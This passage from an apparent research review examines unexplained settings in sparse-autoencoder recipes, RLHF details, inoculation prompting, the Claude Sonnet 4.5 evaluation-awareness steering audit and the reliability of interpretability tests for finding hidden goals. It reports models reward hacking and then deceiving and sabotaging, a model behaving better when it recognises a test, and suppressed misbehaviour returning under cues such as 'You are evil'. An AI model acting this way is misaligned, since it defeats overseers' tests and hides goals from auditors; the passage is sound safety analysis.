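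| Measured | 3 | Adding the pre-act loss; the learning rate; the number of training steps |
| Believed | 2 | The starting values of the encoder's offsets; the batch size |
| None | 18 | JumpReLU; letting the pretended slope adjust every weight and not only the thresholds; the tanh penalty; weighting it by the size of each feature's decoder weights; its steepness, c = 4; the window, ε = 2; the value of λ_S; raising λ_S gradually throughout training; starting values for the decoder's offset, the thresholds and the decoder's weights; two rules for the encoder's starting weights; shuffling the data; the settings of Adam; no weight decay; lowering the learning rate over the last 20% of training; a cap on the size of each update |

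The notes give no reason for 18 of the 26 settings, or 69%. Some of these are standard practice in machine learning, and readers wouldn't expect an informal note to justify them. But 12 of the remaining 20 settings still have no stated reason after excluding six standard ones (shuffling, Adam's settings, the falling learning rate, the cap on updates, the decoder's zero starting offset, and the absence of weight decay, which is a steady pull on the weights towards zero). Even standard practice is not always safe to assume. When a researcher outside Anthropic dropped the shuffling from an earlier version of the recipe, the results seemed to improve.

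A setting without a stated reason may still have a good one. Weighting the penalty by the size of the decoder weights is an example. Without the weighting, an SAE could halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving the strength of every feature and doubling its decoder weights. In April 2024 Anthropic said it believed this weighting was the most important change since its 2023 recipe. The count reflects only what the authors wrote down in January 2025, so the number of settings for which they had no reason at all is probably smaller.

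The stated reasons also vary in how much they explain. In April 2024 the team used batches of 2,048 or 4,096, "which we believe to be under the critical batch size". The critical batch size is the size beyond which larger batches add little benefit. In January 2025 the team gave the same reason, word for word, for batches of 32,768. Both beliefs may be true, but a reason that fits such different batch sizes doesn't determine which one to use.

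The developers give a more informative argument about λ_P, the coefficient of the pre-act loss. A typical feature is inactive on nearly every input, so the pre-act loss acts on it far more often than the other terms do. The developers conclude that λ_P should be smaller than the other coefficients by a factor equal to the share of inputs on which a typical feature activates. If 100 features out of a million are active at once, that share is 1 in 10,000. If 100 out of ten million are active, it is 1 in 100,000, so λ_P should be smaller in a larger SAE. But the recipe sets λ_P to 3 × 10⁻⁶ for SAEs of every size.

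An outsider following the recipe also has to cope with slips in the note. The authors use values of λ_S "around 10" in one paragraph and recommend 20 as a default in another. An earlier version gave the range for the starting decoder weights as ±1/n instead of ±1/√n, where n is the number of activations. Anyone who copied that version for a model with 4,096 activations per layer would have started with weights 64 times too small. The authors later corrected the mistake, but readers had no obvious way to spot it without a theory of what the starting weights should be.

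### Newer recipes

In October 2025 Anthropic added a different way to choose the starting weights. The team picks one real example of the model's activations for each feature, subtracts the average of all the examples, and blends the result with random numbers:

w = s(x − μ) + (1 − s)r

Here x is the example, μ is the average, r is the random part and s sets the blend. The intuition is that activations cluster in some directions more than others, so features initialized in those directions have a head start. "More importantly, this works empirically," the authors add. In their largest SAE, with 524,000 features, the method reduced the number of active features by about 17% and the reconstruction error by about 4%. For a related tool that reads several layers at once, the reductions were about 1% and 2.3%. They used s = 0.8 for SAEs and 0.4 for the other tool, without explaining either number.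 They also report that several more elaborate versions were no better.

Google DeepMind's recipe differs from Anthropic's in many settings. McDougall and colleagues set β₁, which controls how much Adam relies on past gradients, to 0, where Anthropic uses 0.9. They train with batches of 4,096, keep the subtraction at the encoder's input that Anthropic has dropped, and hold every feature's decoder weights at length 1, which Anthropic stopped doing in 2024. Their window ε is 0.001 and Anthropic's is 2. The two teams scale activations differently, but for a model with 4,096 activations this would account for a factor of about 64 out of the 2,000. Both teams produce SAEs that people use, but the two recipes alone don't show whether many of these settings matter little or each works because of the settings around it.

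Later teams often cite earlier work as the reason for their choices. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses JumpReLU for SAEs on Alibaba's Qwen3 models because earlier work had found it slightly better than the alternatives, including TopK, and because Google DeepMind's SAEs had performed well. This is a reasonable way to save effort if the earlier result carries over.

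It may not carry over to transcoders, close relatives of SAEs. An SAE rebuilds the activations it reads, while a transcoder reads the input to one part of a layer and predicts that part's output. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature in one layer can also contribute to the predictions for all later layers, which helps researchers trace a computation through the model. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) describes ByteDance's recipe for cross-layer transcoders. The recipe applies TopK to all 36 layers of a Qwen3 model together, keeping the 360 strongest features for each token regardless of layer.

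The team compared this with three alternatives. With 360 active features, the new method left 27.1% of the variation in the outputs unexplained. Allowing exactly 10 features in each layer left 27.6%. JumpReLU left 32.2% unexplained with an average of 452 active features. It also left 41.2% of features dead, compared with 3.2% for the new method, although it used Anthropic's pre-act loss to prevent this.

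Zhuo and colleagues' experiment shows that the pre-act loss works badly in combination with their other settings, but it doesn't show which setting is to blame. They used Anthropic's coefficient of 3 × 10⁻⁶ unchanged. Each layer of their transcoder has 32,768 features, of which about 10 are meant to be active, so a typical feature activates on 1 token in about 3,300. By Anthropic's argument, a dictionary this small probably needed a coefficient around a hundred times larger. The transcoder also has no encoder offsets, so it could not use the starting offsets that Anthropic thinks are important for avoiding dead features. Zhuo and colleagues identify a further cause: many features die if the sparsity penalty grows too quickly.

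Zhuo and colleagues test their central choice properly and give reasons for several others. They stopped training after 3.2 billion tokens because the loss had levelled off, and they discarded tokens with extremely large activations because these would make training unstable. For the starting weights, the lack of offsets and the method of ranking features, they mostly cite earlier recipes, including Anthropic's. They don't explain why they start with ten times the final number of active features and reduce it over the first quarter of training. So the newest recipe still has unexplained settings, some of them inherited from earlier recipes.

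### Implementation details in RLHF

Alignment training has similar recipes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers from a language model, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The classic algorithm for this last step is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO divides the probability that the model gives an answer after an update by the probability before it. Once this ratio leaves a narrow band, typically 0.8 to 1.2, the algorithm stops rewarding further movement in that direction. The standard explanation for why PPO works is that this limit prevents large, destructive updates.

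Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) tested that account in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*. They found nine extra steps in the standard code for PPO, such as rescaling the rewards and gradually lowering the learning rate, which descriptions of the algorithm had treated as minor or left out. They trained simulated robots to walk using PPO and an older algorithm called TRPO, with and without these steps. The extra steps accounted for most of PPO's advantage over TRPO, and when they were included, PPO did about as well without its limit as with it. For several years, researchers had focused on the wrong part of the method because of a clear and plausible explanation for PPO's success.

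RLHF for language models also turned out to depend on details. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) set out to reproduce OpenAI's early work on summarising Reddit posts, and listed more than 20 details that mattered. One is about how a model learns to stop. Developers pad short training examples to a common length, often with the end-of-text marker. If they also tell the training code to ignore padding, the model never learns to produce the marker, and its summaries run on. Another is to give any summary that lacks the marker a fixed score of −1, regardless of the reward model's score.

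The larger models that Huang and colleagues trained with these details outperformed the one OpenAI had released. Unlike ghost grads, many of the details have an obvious explanation once someone points them out. But they existed mainly in code, and a team that missed one would get a worse model and no error message to explain why.

### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting, a newer trick in alignment training, came with an explanation from the start, which researchers have begun to test. Developers sometimes train a model on examples that teach something useful together with something harmful, such as programs that solve a task by cheating on its tests. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to these examples that asks for the harmful part. Developers leave the instruction out when people use the model.

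Two groups published papers on inoculation prompting in October 2025 under the same main title. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model on answers that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters, with an added instruction to speak Spanish. Without the instruction, the trained model answered in English but still used capitals. The proposed explanation is that the instruction already accounts for the Spanish, so training puts little pressure on the model to speak it by default.

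If this explanation is right, an instruction should work better the more strongly it elicits the unwanted behaviour before training. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) reports correlations between the two of 0.57, 0.57, 0.69 and 0.90 in four settings. A correlation of 0.57 means that how strongly an instruction elicits the behaviour accounts for about a third of the variation in how well it works, and 0.90 means about four-fifths. The explanation is useful but incomplete, because three instructions made a model very sycophantic but worked poorly as inoculation, while an example of cheating placed in the prompt worked well despite eliciting no cheating before training.

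The largest reported effects come from Anthropic. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues trained a model on real coding tasks that it could pass by cheating. The model learned to cheat, and also began to deceive and to sabotage work in unrelated situations. When the training prompt told the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%, even though the model still cheated in over 99% of cases. Anthropic said it had started using the method to train Claude.

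In October 2025, the main weakness was already apparent in a model that Tan and colleagues had inoculated against the general malice that training on insecure code can cause. The model behaved well with an ordinary prompt, but "You are evil" easily brought the malice back. Prompts that mentioned code, including "You write secure code", brought some of it back. The model had learned the behaviour but mostly showed it only under certain conditions.

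Researchers have begun to identify those conditions. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) studies a variant that trains the model to associate an invented word with bad behaviour and puts that word in the training prompts. On familiar kinds of test question, the trained model had a misalignment score of 0.21 without any cue. The score rose to 0.38 when the prompt mentioned a sandbox, 0.43 for a simulation and 0.51 for a quarantine. Prompts saying that the invented word did not apply often raised the score too. This could matter in ordinary use, because a coding agent may well be told truthfully that it is working in a sandbox.

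*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts brought back more of the suppressed behaviour if they produced activations similar to those from the inoculated training examples. This similarity predicted the failures better than similarity in wording or meaning did. The evidence is a correlation, from two behaviours in two sizes of one model family, so it doesn't establish that the similar activations cause the failures. Findings like this could still turn a trick into an explained method, because they help predict where the method will fail.

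Developers still find good instructions partly by trial and error. In *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), the original instructions often failed to produce the unwanted behaviour, perhaps because the models refused harmful requests. The researchers generated ten rewordings and kept the best, which told the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor". *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) reports a way to narrow the range of prompts that bring the behaviour back. The method adds the instruction only to examples with the unwanted trait, and trains on clean examples with neutral prompts, unrelated statements and denials of the instruction.

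The difference between a model that lacks a behaviour and one that rarely shows it by default is crucial to a safety claim, but a tester who uses only ordinary prompts would get much the same result from both. If a developer has used inoculation prompting, testers need to know the instruction it used so that they can try similar prompts.

### The Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit

The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 relied on steering to suppress the model's evaluation awareness. The model's rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing misalignment tests had fallen to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests.

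The researchers built their steering vectors from contrastive prompts, which are pairs that differ mainly in the property of interest. According to Hua, in *Tim Hua's Shortform*, these included versions of "The following is a fiction/real scenario". The basic calculation is simple:

v = (average activations on "fiction" prompts) − (average activations on "real" prompts)

h′ = h − αv

Here h is the model's activations during the test, and α sets how strongly the researchers steer. Subtracting v should make the model treat the scenario as real. The researchers also steered with SAE features related to evaluations, which had become more active during training. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that these features responded to a set of emails designed to tempt the model into blackmail.

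When an evaluation-awareness vector was subtracted, the model's output mentioned much less often that it might be in a test, and its rate of misbehaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. Some attempts at steering produced no rise. Even with its awareness suppressed, the model behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models.

Subtracting any vector disturbs a model and might make it misbehave for reasons unrelated to tests. As a control, the researchers also steered with randomly chosen SAE features to check whether any vector of similar size would have the same effect. This control can't establish that v represents only evaluation awareness. For example, a model that treats a scenario as fiction may also represent it as one where nobody can get hurt, and v would include that difference too.

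The 8% is therefore a poor estimate of how often the model would misbehave in real use. The true figure could be higher, because the steering suppressed only part of the model's awareness of being tested, or lower, because the vector's side effects could have inflated the measured rate. The audit is much better evidence that the original 0% depended partly on the model recognising the tests. That conclusion doesn't require knowing how the model represents a test or which value of α theory would recommend. If steering had left the rate at 0%, the result would have been harder to interpret, because the model might have been safe or the vector might not have worked.

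### Reasons that stay unpublished

Developers' notes are good evidence of what the developers did not understand. A company gains little by admitting that a bug improved its results or that it set a number "in an unprincipled way", so readers can probably believe such admissions. The reasons developers give for their choices deserve more caution, since a team can adopt a step because it lowered the loss and think of an explanation afterwards, and developers rarely record which came first.

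These notes are much weaker evidence of how common unexplained tricks are. The count of 18 settings out of 26 comes from one note by one team, and that team publishes more about its methods than most. Companies publish far less about how they train the models they sell. Anthropic has said that it uses inoculation prompting for Claude, for example, but outsiders don't know how many instructions it tried or how it chose among them. Unpublished recipes could be worse explained than published ones, because nobody has had to justify them to a reader, or better explained, because companies can afford ablations that they never release. To find out, someone would need access to a developer's experiment logs, with the reason for each setting written down when the team adopted it.

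## Controlled tests of tools built from tricks

Developers rarely publish such logs, but outsiders can still test the finished tool. They can try it on data where they know the right answer, disable part of it and see whether its scores fall, or retrain it after changing one arbitrary setting. Researchers have run many of these tests on SAEs since 2025, with mostly discouraging results. Some of the scores researchers use to judge SAEs have also done badly in tests, which makes it harder to say how good the tools are.

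### Synthetic data with known features

Nobody has a list of the concepts a real language model represents, so nobody can count how many of them an SAE has found. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* by creating artificial data with known features. The features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and each input was a sum of about 20 of them at varying strengths. The researchers then trained four SAE designs, each with 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at once to match the data.

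The designs included TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. BatchTopK keeps the strongest features across a whole batch of inputs, so some inputs get more than 20 features and others fewer. Matryoshka has to rebuild each input from smaller subsets of its dictionary as well as from the whole dictionary.

When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the inputs. But TopK recovered 43% of the true features, while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them very common. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, and the other three recovered almost none but still accounted for about 67% of the variation.

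So an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well from the wrong features. Most developers have judged recipes by reconstruction error, but a low error doesn't show that the SAE found the right features. The problem is more serious for an auditor, because a feature for a hidden goal would probably be rare, and the SAEs missed the rare features.

Korznikov and colleagues think TopK did better because it allows exactly 20 features for every input, which leaves training less room to find another combination that works equally well. This explanation is plausible but untested. The result is slightly surprising because the number of active features in the data varied, typically between about 15 and 25, and BatchTopK and JumpReLU can follow that variation but TopK can't.

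The invented data were simpler than real activations in that the features occurred independently of each other. Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic data would only be harder. But the features were also unusually crowded, with 20 active in a space of 100 dimensions. In the real model they tested next, a typical SAE had 160 active in a space of 2,304, or nearly three times as many dimensions per active feature. The 7% to 9% is therefore a poor estimate of how much an SAE recovers from a real model. It does show that an SAE can reconstruct its input well while recovering very few of the underlying features.

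### Trained SAEs against partly random ones

For real models, researchers usually rely on a few indirect scores. To measure interpretability, they have one language model describe what seems to activate a feature and another use that description to predict which passages will activate it. To measure probing, they pick the single feature that best separates two categories, such as positive and negative reviews, and check how accurately it classifies new examples. To measure editing, they copy feature strengths from the word "Tokyo" to the word "Paris". A good edit changes the model's answer about which country Paris is in to Japan, but leaves its answer about which language Parisians speak as French.

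Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions that could not learn properly. In one version, they chose the decoder's directions at random and kept them fixed during training, and in another they did the same with the encoder's directions. In a milder version, training could move each decoder direction a limited distance from its random start. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model.

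| Version of the SAE | Share of variation explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

A null test works much like a placebo in a drug trial. If an SAE scores well because training has found the model's own concepts, a version that can't learn its directions should score much worse. If that version scores nearly as well, the SAE's high score is not evidence that training found the concepts, although training may still have found them.

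The scores did poorly on this test. Korznikov and colleagues report that their baselines scored close to fully trained SAEs: 0.87 versus 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 versus 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 versus 0.72 for editing.

These pairs make the baselines look somewhat better than they were, because each pair uses whichever baseline did best on that test. No single baseline matched the trained SAE on everything, and the one that came closest in probing was far behind in editing. Across 30 comparisons on two models, the trained SAEs were significantly better at probing in 21 and at editing in 20, and they always explained more of the variation.

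The baselines were also less random than they sound. Each one froze only half of the SAE and let the other half learn. In the mild version, a direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, training could build each direction from 0.8 parts of the random start and 0.6 parts of anything it liked:

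d = 0.8r + 0.6u

Here r is the random start and u is a perpendicular direction that training chooses. In a space of 2,304 numbers, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, so a learned part of 0.6 leaves a lot of room for learning. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random start would almost never be close enough for training to reach a given concept's exact direction. Their calculation is correct, but a partial match may be enough to edit a model. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, which reduces the learned part to about 0.31, the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64.

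These objections weaken the result but don't overturn it. Guessing would score 0.5 on the probing test, so the trained SAE scored 0.22 above chance, and the version with a completely random encoder scored 0.14 above. Most of the trained SAE's margin over chance therefore doesn't require it to have learned which inputs should activate which feature. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match a concept by luck.

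Korznikov and colleagues also found that partly random TopK SAEs scored about as well as trained ones on Gemma. This doesn't establish their conclusion that TopK's success on synthetic data was an artefact of the simplified setting. If good and poor dictionaries can get similar scores, the scores can't be used to show that TopK's dictionary was poor.

Defenders of SAEs reply that features may be meaningful in groups even if individual features are not. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by probing with the best five features instead of one, and the trained SAEs beat the best baseline by only 3% to 8%. They add that researchers label and steer with individual features, so relying on groups would give up much of what people use SAEs for. Another reply is that the scores are at fault. Korznikov and colleagues agree, and describe their work as a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict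 against SAEs as a paradigm".

Defenders also argue that critics test SAEs on the wrong task. An example is *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025), cited in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026). Probing and editing both start from a concept the researcher already has in mind, so tests of them may miss what SAEs do best.

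### Random seeds

An arbitrary number called the seed sets the random weights from which an SAE starts training. If an SAE found the concepts a model really uses, changing the seed should make little difference.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that changing the random seed greatly changes which features an SAE learns. When they trained SAEs with 131,000 features on part of Meta's Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They saw the same problem in three language models. SAEs with the older ReLU design were more consistent than TopK ones, even at the same level of sparsity. TopK has near-perfect recovery on synthetic data, and these results are better evidence than the partly random baselines that this doesn't carry over to real models.

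In an earlier post on the same problem, EleutherAI, the research group where Paulo and Belrose work, reported that many of the unshared features were interpretable. This fits the idea that each SAE may find a different sample of a much larger set of real concepts. But larger samples from a fixed set should overlap more, and the group found that larger SAEs overlapped less. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE's features are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

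*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), a later study, is more encouraging. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 that differed only in their seeds. On average, a feature from one SAE had a close match in about 75% of the others. Most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable ones activated less often, and their descriptions were more often about word fragments than meanings. Removing them did little harm to reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions, even when the team removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones.

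Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features lay in much the same region of the activation space in every run, but the SAEs divided that region differently each time. This supports the reply that features can be meaningful in groups.

It is less reassuring for an audit, because a hidden goal that affects a model's behaviour in a few situations would also be rare and contribute little to its predictions on ordinary text. Training several SAEs and pooling their features would help, but not much for the least stable features. If a feature appears in 5% of runs, there is a 36% chance that 20 runs would all miss it. Gerasimov and colleagues built an SAE from pooled features that was more stable and reconstructed activations about as well, but they did this by keeping the features that appeared most often, and an auditor might need the others.

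Claims to have fixed the seed problem also need controlled tests. Archetypal SAEs, which tie their directions to examples from the data, had seemed much more consistent across runs. *Aligned Training* (2026), which proposes a different fix, attributes the improvement to the runs having the same starting weights.

### The number of active features

Developers must also choose a sparsity level, the average number of features that are active at once. They have usually treated this as a trade-off with reconstruction error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, argue that there is a correct level and that most public SAEs are below it.

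An SAE allowed too few active features can learn features that mix separate concepts. For example, a model might represent two concepts with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the concepts might usually occur together, giving the activations (1, 1). If the SAE can use only one feature at a time, a correct feature rebuilds only (1, 0), leaving a squared error of 1. A mixed feature with the direction (0.71, 0.71) rebuilds (1, 1) almost perfectly, so training favors it even though the model has no such concept.

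Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found this in synthetic data with 50 features, about 11 of them active at a time. An SAE limited to 11 active features learned all 50 correctly, but when the limit was 5, every feature it learned was a mixture. They then built an SAE by hand from the 50 correct features, with the same limit of 5. Its reconstruction error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the SAE that had learned the wrong features. A developer who compared the two by reconstruction error at equal sparsity, the usual method, would have rejected the correct one.

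Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate the right number of active features for a real model by finding the number at which most features are close to perpendicular to a typical input. They use this test because a feature that mixes several concepts will partly match inputs that contain any of them. For Gemma 2 2B and a small Llama model, the estimate was roughly 200, which was also about where probing worked best. Many public SAEs have fewer than 100 active features. The partly random baselines had 160 in the main comparison, so a badly chosen number probably doesn't explain why trained SAEs beat them by so little.

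Anthropic's January 2025 recipe did well in these experiments. On the synthetic data, a wide range of values for its sparsity penalty led to nearly the right number of active features, an advantage Anthropic hadn't mentioned. A trick can evidently work better than its developers have reason to expect.

Raising the number of active features can make rare features less stable, though. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the features active on a passage stayed active when it was reworded without changing its meaning. The study trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 with three dictionary sizes and three limits on active features, and looked at rare features, defined as those active on 0.5% to 5% of samples. Rare features stayed active after rewording about 65% of the time with 32 active features, but only about 50% of the time with 128. Dictionary size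 hardly mattered. Reconstruction improved as the limit rose, so anyone watching only the reconstruction error would have thought the SAE was getting better.

The cause seems to be the cutoff between the features that TopK keeps and those it discards. With a higher limit, the scores on either side of the cutoff are closer together, so a small change in wording can push a feature below it. Rewording switched off 94% of the features nearest the cutoff and under 1% of those farthest from it. Huang and colleagues added a training step to keep the scores of active features above those of the closest discarded ones, and on new text the survival rate of rare features rose from 47% to 56%. The same step did not help on a larger Gemma model.

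These two studies have opposite implications, and neither gives a developer an exact number to use. Both do indicate that reconstruction error is a bad guide. Huang and colleagues left out features active on less than 0.5% of samples because they had too little data to measure them. This matters to an auditor because a feature for a hidden goal could easily be in that group.

### Testing the benchmarks

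The standard alternative to reconstruction error is SAEBench, a collection of tests that includes probing and editing. Chanin (2026) examined six of its measures in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* Chanin ran them repeatedly on the same SAE to see how much the scores varied, tracked the scores during training, and tried most of the measures on synthetic data with known right answers.

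Two measures failed badly. Both switch off the features most closely linked to some attribute and check the effect on simple classifiers. When targeted probe perturbation switched off 50 or more features, SAEs scored lower the longer they had trained. Spurious correlation removal gave a perfect SAE, built from the true features, a lower score than 11 of 35 ordinary ones. When it switched off 500 features instead of 10, better SAEs tended to get worse scores. Chanin recommends against using either measure.

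The other tests were better, but noisier than researchers had assumed. On the standard probing test, two single-run scores must differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The trained SAE scored about 0.03 higher than the best partly random one. Korznikov and colleagues averaged three runs, which reduces the noise, but this lead was still not statistically significant.

Chanin also compared four variants of one SAE design, which is closer to what developers do when deciding whether to adopt a trick. Each variant was trained with three seeds, and on many of the measures a different variant scored best for each seed. A team that trained each variant once would have chosen between them more or less at random. The choice also becomes less trustworthy as a team tries more variants.

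The measures that best separated the variants mostly measured reconstruction, and this kind of measure gave the wrong SAE a better score in synthetic data. The most reliable alternative was a newer version of the probing test, which uses 113 datasets instead of 5. Chanin thinks larger and more varied datasets would improve the other tests too.

One common interpretability test can be passed without reading the explanation being scored. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examines scores on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features. In this test, a language model reads a description of a feature and a short passage with some tokens marked, then decides whether the marked tokens fit the description. The software had cut most of the passages so that the feature's strongest activation fell exactly in the middle. A rule that ignores the description and answers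 "yes" whenever the middle token is marked was right 97.9% of the time (averaging its accuracy on correct and incorrect examples), compared with 83.8% for the language models that read the descriptions.

The website had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software's code. A rule that only counted the marks, and so depended less on the reconstruction, still reached 96.9%.

The language models did not necessarily use the shortcut in the data. In the few cases where the middle-token rule gave the wrong answer, the models rarely followed it. Chen also tested whether the shortcut changed which features scored best, and found no evidence that it did. After Chen removed the position clue, one scoring model's predictions had a correlation of 0.33 with the real activations when it was given the right descriptions, and 0.01 when it was given shuffled ones. This suggests that the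 descriptions do contain real information, but a score of 84% can't establish this if a rule that ignores the description gets 98%. Chen therefore recommends always reporting the best such rule's score beside the model's.

The shortcut probably doesn't explain why partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, because Korznikov and colleagues asked about whole passages rather than marked tokens. Nobody has established another explanation.

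### Simple alternatives

Even with an accurate score, a developer would not know whether to use an SAE, since a simpler tool might do the job better. Two studies from 2025, both summarised by Chanin, compared SAEs with simpler tools. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues) compared probes built from SAE features with plain logistic regression on the activations, about the simplest probe there is. Logistic regression did better in conditions chosen because SAEs might have been expected to help, such as few training examples, wrong labels, or new data that differed from the training data.

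In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues compared ways of steering a model towards a given concept. SAE features did worse than asking for the concept in the prompt, and worse than a difference in averages, the calculation behind the contrastive vectors in the Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit. Google DeepMind's disappointing results with SAE probes fit this pattern.

These comparisons are more useful for a safety claim than most of the benchmark scores, because they test tasks a developer might want to do. They suggest that someone who needs to detect a known kind of deception, and has labelled examples of it, should start with an ordinary probe, because an SAE would add many unexplained settings without an obvious benefit.

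But defenders of SAEs emphasise discovery, because nobody can collect labelled examples of a goal that nobody has thought of. The best-known success is Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, where SAE features were among the clues that led teams to the model's hidden objective of exploiting flaws in reward models.

A discovery like this doesn't require the SAE to be complete or stable, because the team can check its suspicion in other ways, such as by provoking the behaviour. The 30% overlap between seeds doesn't matter if the SAE the team uses contains the relevant feature. But the successful teams also searched the training data, and the game did not compare the same investigation with and without SAEs. It therefore shows that SAEs can contribute to finding a hidden goal, but not how often they would or whether the teams would have succeeded without them.

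### Model organisms and how people make them

To find out how often a tool succeeds, researchers need many model organisms. The results also need to depend on the tool rather than on accidents of how the organisms were made. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) tested whether this second condition holds.

The researchers gave small language models one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military discussions. They instilled each quirk in seven ways. Three methods trained a finished model on example conversations, on invented documents such as news articles, or on pairs of better and worse answers. Three more did the same but mixed in unrelated data. The last added the quirk to the data for a normal stage of the model's original training, which is probably closer to how a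 real flaw would arise. They made 61 of these models with quirks, called model organisms, from two base models.

The team adjusted the training so that organisms with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Otherwise, a tool might do better on some organisms only because their quirk was stronger. Szablewski and colleagues write that existing collections of model organisms mostly don't control for this.

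They then tried steering, an activation oracle (a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations), and two tools that translate activations into the words they would lead the model to predict. How well each tool worked varied widely with the training method, even for the same quirk at the same strength. The best method for one quirk was often not the best for another, or on the other base model. The organisms that had picked up their quirk during normal training were usually among the hardest to read with the oracle and with steering.

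Copying a quirk from one model to another made it even harder to find. The team trained a fresh model from the other family on answers written by some of the organisms. The oracle identified the quirk 41% of the time in the original organisms and 16% of the time in the copies. For copies of organisms trained on pairs of answers, the rate was about 6%. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the original training data may have an unnatural style that leaves an obvious trace, which the copies don't inherit.

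They also tried SAEs, but left them out of the main comparison because they found "little valid signal" from them. SAEs had succeeded in the auditing game, but this test used much smaller models and different quirks, so it doesn't refute that success. It does mean a developer can't cite that success as a detection rate for SAEs in general.

The organisms are therefore made by recipes too. A tool that finds the flaw in nine out of ten organisms made one way might find it in far fewer made another way. The tools also generally worked best when they could compare an organism with the model it came from. Someone auditing a new model for a flaw that arose during training may have no version without the flaw to compare it with.

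Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on organisms made in many different ways, including copies. This would give a more accurate detection rate, and a tool that failed on most of them would be a poor basis for claiming that a model has no hidden goal. A tool that passed would still have been tested only on flaws that people know how to create, in models that already exist. A more capable future model might acquire a goal in some other way or represent it differently.

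## Explanations found after a trick was adopted

An explanation of why a trick works can sometimes establish how a tool will behave on a new model, which tests on existing models can't do. For this, the explanation must identify something that developers can measure in the new model before they use the tool. Mean subtraction is a good example. Teams had been adding and dropping the step since 2023, and Simon and colleagues later worked out what it does in enough detail to predict how many features would be dead without it.

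### Why features are dead before training starts

Since identical SAEs had almost no dead features on GPT-2 and 72% on AlphaFold3, the difference had to come from the activations.

An SAE's offsets start at zero unless someone builds the subtraction in. A feature's score is then the dot product of its weights w with the activations x, which Simon and colleagues split in two:

w · x = w · μ + w · (x − μ)

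Here μ is the average of the activations over many inputs. The term w · μ is a constant shift, and w · (x − μ) is the part of the score that varies with the input. Suppose one activation is always about 1,000 and the others vary around zero by about 1. A feature whose starting weight on the large activation is 0.01 gets a shift of +10, and a feature with a weight of −0.01 gets −10. The varying part typically changes the score by only about 1, so the feature with the positive weight is active on every input and the one with the negative weight is dead.

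How many features this affects depends on a single ratio:

γ = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

σ lists the standard deviation of each activation, and the bars mean the length of a list (the square root of the sum of its squares). Features start with random weights, so their shifts follow a bell curve centred on zero. For a model with d activations, the standard deviation of this curve is ‖μ‖/√d, and that of the responsive part is about ‖σ‖/√d. The √d cancels in the ratio, so a given γ has the same effect in small models and large ones.

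A feature survives the ReLU if its score rises above zero on at least one input. Over 100,000 inputs, the responsive part should reach about C = 4.26 of its own standard deviations once. A feature is therefore dead if its shift is further below zero than that:

Share dead by ReLU = Φ(−C/γ)

Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point x standard deviations above the mean. The number of inputs matters little, since C rises only to 4.75 for a million inputs.

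Under TopK, a feature also has to be among the k highest of n on some input. When γ is large, the shifts almost completely fix the ranking, so the score a feature has to beat is about the same for every input:

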